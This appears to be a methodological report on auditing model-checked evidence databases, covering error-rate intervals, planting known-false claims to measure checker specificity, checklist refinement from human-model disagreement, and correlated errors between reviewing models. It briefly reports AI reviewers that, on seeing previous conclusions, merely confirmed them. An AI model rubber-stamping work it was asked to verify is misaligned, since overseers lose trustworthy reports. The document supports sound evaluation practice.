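Suppose the reviewers check 60 entries and find no errors. If 5% of all entries were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An error rate of about 5% is therefore still just plausible, and in a database of 10,000 entries it would mean 500 wrong ones. When reviewers find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ the number of entries checked, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 entries without an error.

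Now suppose they find six errors in 60, or 10%. A common way to get the 95% range is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.10 and n = 60, this gives 4.7% to 20.1%, so the publisher of 10,000 entries could have anywhere from about 500 to about 2,000 wrong ones. Several entries from the same paper may also share one misreading, so it is better to sample at most one entry per paper.

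Two people should mark the sample independently, because human reviewers make mistakes too. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 201 systematic reviews that found at least one data extraction error in 85.1% of them. Two researchers separately rechecked every item in the paper's own reference answers against the original articles, and a third settled the remaining disagreements.

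When two reviewers work independently, their results can also be used to estimate roughly how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the errors the first one found, so probably catches about half of all errors. Their six errors would then be about half the total, or about 12 overall. Together the reviewers found ten, so both missed about two. The number missed is probably higher, since errors that are hard for one person to spot tend to be hard for another.

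### Planting false claims

A checker who approves everything will find no errors, however bad the entries are. A publisher can detect this by planting claims known to be false and measuring specificity, the share of false claims the checker rejects. Ahmed and colleagues could measure specificity because clinicians had already judged which hypotheses were unsupported.

Good planted claims resemble the mistakes models make. A publisher can take a sound entry and reverse the direction of the effect, widen the population, change "is associated with" to "causes", or attach a real paper that doesn't support the claim. The checkers shouldn't know which entries are planted. They also need to be given some claims known to be true, because otherwise a checker who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The publisher must remove the planted false claims afterwards.

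Suppose the checkers reject 32 of 40 planted false claims. Their specificity is then 80%, with a 95% range of about 65% to 90%. If they found six errors in 60 ordinary entries and raised no false alarms, the sample probably contained about 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 errors, an error rate of 12.5% instead of 10%. This correction assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as natural ones. The publisher can also run the same planted claims through the model that screens new entries. Low specificity does the most harm there if few of the incoming claims are true.

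### Finding unclear questions

When human checkers and a model disagree, the question may be at fault. Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues used such disagreements to improve a checklist in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (August 2026). The checklist has 21 yes-or-no questions about how well papers report a statistical method for grouping people by how they change over time. Five models applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that experts had already marked.

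The language models matched the experts least often, only about 10% of the time, on whether a paper included plots "for each model", meaning each statistical model the researchers had tried. The language models tended to answer yes when they found one plot, while the experts required plots for every statistical model. A question about the distribution of the variables led to similar disagreement, because the language models accepted basic descriptive statistics and the experts wanted formal tests.

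The researchers split questions that covered two things, added examples to vague ones and dropped four. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73 on the same studies. With the new checklist, kappa was 0.41–0.72 on two other topics.

Some of that gain must come from dropping difficult questions. The experts had also marked the original studies with the old checklist, which the researchers matched to the new one where they could. Better agreement on single questions didn't always improve the ranking of whole studies. GPT-5 mini's kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between its ranking and the experts' fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The checklist measures how fully a paper reports its methods, so a high score doesn't mean its causal claims are strong.

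A publisher can still use the method. If people and models often disagree on "Does the source support the claim?", separate questions about the population, the comparison and the causal verb should show which part they disagree on.

### Can a second model check the first?

A second model is much cheaper than a second person and usually a better check than asking the first model again. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). When the model that wrote the work, Claude Opus 4.6 according to the logs, reviewed it twice, it caught 64 of the errors (43%). One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 (57%).

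That doesn't prove that variety helped, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference that could be chance. The mixed pair also missed 65 of the 150 errors.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found a larger advantage in a task where models point to objects in images. A second attempt by GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while a different model exposed 14.

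Shared errors limit what a second model can catch. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

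The three models together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Suppose a publisher has two models check 1,000 entries, and each gets 8% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 entries. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 48, so the second model would miss 60% of the first one's 80 errors.

Better models don't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models, even from different companies, shared more of their errors.

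Agreement between models is most useful for simple facts. Sanlier and colleagues had four models extract 22 details from each of 91 articles on AI in brain imaging. When all four agreed, they matched the reference answer 96.6% of the time on simple details, 73.2% on medium ones and 38.1% on complex ones, which were mostly about methods. The 38.1% figure comes from only 21 cases, and the scoring counted some differences in wording as errors. Still, grading evidence is much more like extracting a complex detail than a simple one.

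A publisher can therefore send entries to a person whenever two models disagree, but should keep auditing a random sample of the entries they agree on. The second model should see the claim and the source but not the first model's verdict. Song describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers that could see previous conclusions merely confirmed them.

A publisher can directly measure how much two models' mistakes overlap by planting false claims. If each model accepts 12 of 40 false claims, and nine of the claims they accept are the same, the second model catches only three of the first model's mistakes.
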